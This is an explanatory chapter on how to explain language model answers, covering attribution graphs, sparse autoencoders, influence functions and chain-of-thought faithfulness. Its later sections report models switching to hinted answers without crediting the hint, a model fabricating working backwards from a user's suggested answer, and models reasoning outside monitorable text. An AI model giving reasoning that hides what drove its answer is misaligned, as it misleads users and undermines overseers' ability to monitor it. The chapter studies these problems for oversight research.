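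Nobody programmed either path, and even the model's developers find such strategies inscrutable, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add by a separate process. That would account for the mismatch, though they did not trace how the model produced the explanation.

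The model's account of carrying is still a good justification because it proves that the answer is 95. The two paths guarantee the right answer only if the rough sum is always less than 5 away from the true one. A teacher would prefer the model's account, but an engineer looking for sums the model might get wrong would need the trace.

### Finding the parts and naming them

A trace needs parts that people can understand, and single neurons rarely qualify. Most of them respond to several unrelated things, probably because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers look for more useful parts with a *sparse autoencoder*. Like the autoencoder that searched for unusual prescriptions, it learns to rebuild its input, in this case the activity x of a group of neurons. It does so from a large set of patterns called internal features, and it pays a penalty for using them. Training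 minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt activity, fᵢ (never negative) is the strength of internal feature i, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose two neurons have activities of 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three patterns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activity exactly by adding 3 times the first pattern to 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ. It could also use 5 times the third pattern alone, with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours this option. The third pattern might stand for a concept that neither neuron represents by itself.

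This is unsupervised learning, and people have to choose the number of internal features and the value of λ, much as they choose k in k-means. Like the diabetes clusters, the internal features come without names. Researchers usually look at texts in which an internal feature is strongly active and write a label, or have another language model write one. Lindsey and colleagues call some of their labels "very rough interpretations".

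The part that adds 6 and 9 was also active in citations of scientific papers and in a table of astronomical observations, where it helped to predict the minute at which a measurement would end. Someone who saw only the citations might have mislabeled it "publication years". The researchers could identify it because they had recorded its activity on 10,000 sums, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99.

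A label can correctly predict when an internal feature is active and still be wrong about the feature's effect. Lindsey and colleagues often found features that became active just before a particular word, such as "Austin", but made that word less likely. A person or model that saw only the texts where such a feature was active might well label it "about to say Austin". If a second model writes the label, someone has to check that model's work too.

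### Building a trace and testing it

Anthropic's researchers produced the traces with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) describes the method. The transcoder learns to imitate what a large part of the network computes, rather than to rebuild its own input, so it can replace that part. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million internal features.

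For each prompt, the researchers replaced the original neurons with this substitute and added terms for whatever it failed to reproduce. They calculated how strongly each active internal feature affected the others and the output, removed the parts with little influence, and grouped similar features by hand. The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, the researchers changed internal features in the real model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The graph showed a step from Dallas to Texas, then one from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed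 the features for Dallas, it named other state capitals. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two steps only partly explain the answer.

The researchers tested the addition trace in a similar way on a citation of the journal *Polymer*. The cited paper was in volume 36, and the year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the paper appeared in 1995. When they replaced the part of the model that adds 6 and 9 with one that adds 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the part was labeled correctly, since 9 and 9 make 18, which has the same last digit as the new prediction.

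Such tests are less conclusive when they measure effects inside the network, because the technique sometimes guarantees that the results will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore relied most on changes in the final output. They also chose their labels before running the tests, which made it harder to adjust a label to fit a result.

The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model did. A part of the network called attention determines which earlier words the model draws on at each point, and the method takes this as given. If an answer depends mainly on why the model attended to one word and not another, the graph may miss the explanation. Other researchers can now make and test such graphs with *circuit-tracer*,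 an open-source tool on PyPI for models that already have transcoders.

### Which training texts made the difference?

A trace shows how the model added 36 and 59 but not what it learned this from. The obvious way to find out whether a document mattered is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for every document. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining:

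I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document, z′ is the answer to explain, and L is the loss. The last term, ∇L(z), describes how the document influences the model's weights. The middle term, H⁻¹, adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains those weights. The first term describes how a change in the weights would affect the loss on the answer. A large positive result means that the model would have assigned the answer a lower probability without the document.

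A model consisting of a single number shows how the estimate works. If the model is trained to minimize squared error on the values 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8, it ends up at their average, 4. Without the 8, it would end up at 3. The influence method estimates the effect of removing the 8 by dividing its distance from the trained model, which is 4, by the number of examples, 5. This predicts that the model would move by 0.8, to 3.2 instead of the true value of 3. With thousands of examples, the error would usually be tiny.

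The formula is harder to apply to large networks. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that it assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does, and that H is too large to calculate exactly. The formula can also miss the effect of a group of documents. A model has probably seen thousands of pages of arithmetic. Removing any one might not affect its answer to 36 + 59, although removing all of them could.

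Sindlinger and colleagues tested the method by training small language models on a large body of text, then training them again without the sentences that had a certain property. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences must have mattered, and a good influence method should rank them highly. The method worked well for one grammatical pattern, as in "There are few cars". For that pattern, up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences were among those removed.

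It worked less well for facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. In the models trained on Wikipedia, at most 26 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. With the method that was most reliable overall, 66 percent of the sentences ranked as most influential mentioned only one half. Some of these may have helped, since a model can learn about Paris from sentences that never mention France. Others were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because the method gives extra weight to words in very short texts.

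Other results are also mixed. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues applied them to larger models. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. Ruis and colleagues caution that the method estimates changes in a loss, and they know of no evidence that it predicts whether a model's text will be correct. For now, an influence score is a reason to examine a document, but showing that the document was responsible requires retraining the model.

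The three kinds of explanation therefore differ in what they could tell someone who asks why the model answered 95.

| Explanation | What it could offer | How to test it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | "I carried the 1" | Change the reasoning, or something it leaves out, and see whether the answer changes | It can omit or misdescribe what affected the answer |
| Internal mechanism | A rough sum near 92 and a last digit of 5 | Suppress or swap internal features | It covers only some prompts, and people have to name the parts |
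| Training documents | Pages of arithmetic (nobody has identified which) | Retrain without them | Influence scores are unreliable, and retraining is expensive |

### When a hint changes the answer

Stated reasoning is much easier to obtain than a trace or an influence score, so it matters how often it is incomplete. Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had presumably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the hint appeared in the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 25 percent of the time and in that of DeepSeek-R1 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

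Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. According to one hint, a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer; according to another, the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation; and according to a third, the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the suggested answer.

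For the main measure, Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning had presented the hint as something the answer depended on. It judged that the reasoning had done so in 69.7 percent of cases overall, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Model size made little difference. Rates were lowest for the hint about an earlier conversation (35.5 percent) and highest for the stolen answer key (79.4 percent).

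These figures depend heavily on the definition. A second measure, which required only certain keywords, gave 97.3 percent for the professor hint, compared with 53.9 percent on the main measure. The models' reasoning apparently almost always mentioned the professor, but often did not present the professor's opinion as the basis for the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study and 39 percent in the earlier one. Young attributes the higher score to more explicit hints, a broader definition and possibly an updated model, so it is not good evidence that reasoning has become more faithful.

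Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. Any change in a prompt can alter an answer, and about a third of random switches to a wrong answer would match the suggestion by chance. In those cases, reasoning that left out the hint would be faithful, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

Users who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the chain of thought. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, 93 percent of the chains of thought mentioned it and none of the final answers did.

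Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a problem that required it to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. They told the model that someone had worked out the answer by hand as 4. Its written working gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4, but the true value is about 0.755. The trace showed that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the working changed to match it. For an easier problem involving the square root of 64, the model calculated the root properly whatever answer they suggested.

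### Reasoning that is not written down

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any steps, and newer models can do more of their reasoning that way. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's models did better without written reasoning if pretraining had given them a lower *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. (A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens.) Some changes to the network's architecture also improved performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could make it easier for a model to control what its chain of thought contained.

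Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect proxies for how much people can learn from a chain of thought, but they expect chains of thought to become less informative as models improve. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down may still write out its reasoning, but if its chain of thought is short or missing, that is weaker evidence that it did little reasoning.

The trend may be speeding up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. All the figures come from one set of text, taken from OpenAI's own code. The pseudonymous researcher draganover (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that every leading developer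 should publish, as OpenAI has, how perplexity relates to what its models can do without written reasoning. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers have said OpenAI's Astra model already reasons less in visible text.

Developers might be able to counteract this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's answer. It helped with all three models whose reasoning the team had deliberately made less informative, and it made ordinary models' reasoning more relevant to their answers. But reasoning can predict an answer well without having produced it, just as the missed-payments rule predicted the decisions of a network that relied on postcodes.

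### Can stated reasons be the model's reasons?

People disagree about whether the reasons a model gives are ever really its own. On a strict view, a reason for an answer has to be part of what produced that answer. The model's explanation that it carried the 1 doesn't qualify, because the model wrote it after answering, so it can't have caused the answer, and it doesn't describe what did.

A chain of thought is a better candidate for an explanation, because the model writes it before the answer and calculates the answer partly from it. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young describes, tested how much answers depend on this written reasoning by cutting chains of thought short, rewording them and inserting mistakes. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. Where a mistake in the reasoning changes the answer, it is reasonable to say that the reasoning helped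 to produce the answer.

Even then, the working may leave out part of how the model reached its answer. In the cosine problem, 0.8 probably helped to produce the 4 that followed, but the model had chosen 0.8 because of the user's suggestion. Someone who read only the working would have thought the model had calculated the cosine.

Others set a less demanding standard. Baker and colleagues, also cited by Young, argue that a chain of thought can be very informative about a model's behaviour without mirroring its internal calculations. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than looking at actions and outputs alone. The text can be useful in this way even if it is not an accurate account of the model's process. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates usefulness from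 accuracy by measuring whether people can follow the reasoning and whether it contains every step needed for the answer. If a model guessed an answer and then added a textbook proof, the text could do well on both measures without showing how the model reached the answer.

A defender of stated reasons could also point out that people often misreport how they reached a decision but still count as having reasons. Zerilli's argument about public officials would extend this to machines, provided that their stated reasons help people predict what they will do. The hint experiments show that they sometimes don't. If a model gives a scientific argument for answer C, then switches to B when told that a professor prefers B, its argument for C would not have helped anyone predict the switch.

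The best policy is to treat a language model's stated reason as a hypothesis about the model and test it. Suppose a bank's language model recommends refusing a loan and cites two missed payments. The bank could remove the missed payments from the application and run the model several times, to allow for chance. If the recommendation stayed the same, the stated reason would be false or incomplete. If it changed, the missed payments would have mattered, but something the model never mentioned might have mattered too.
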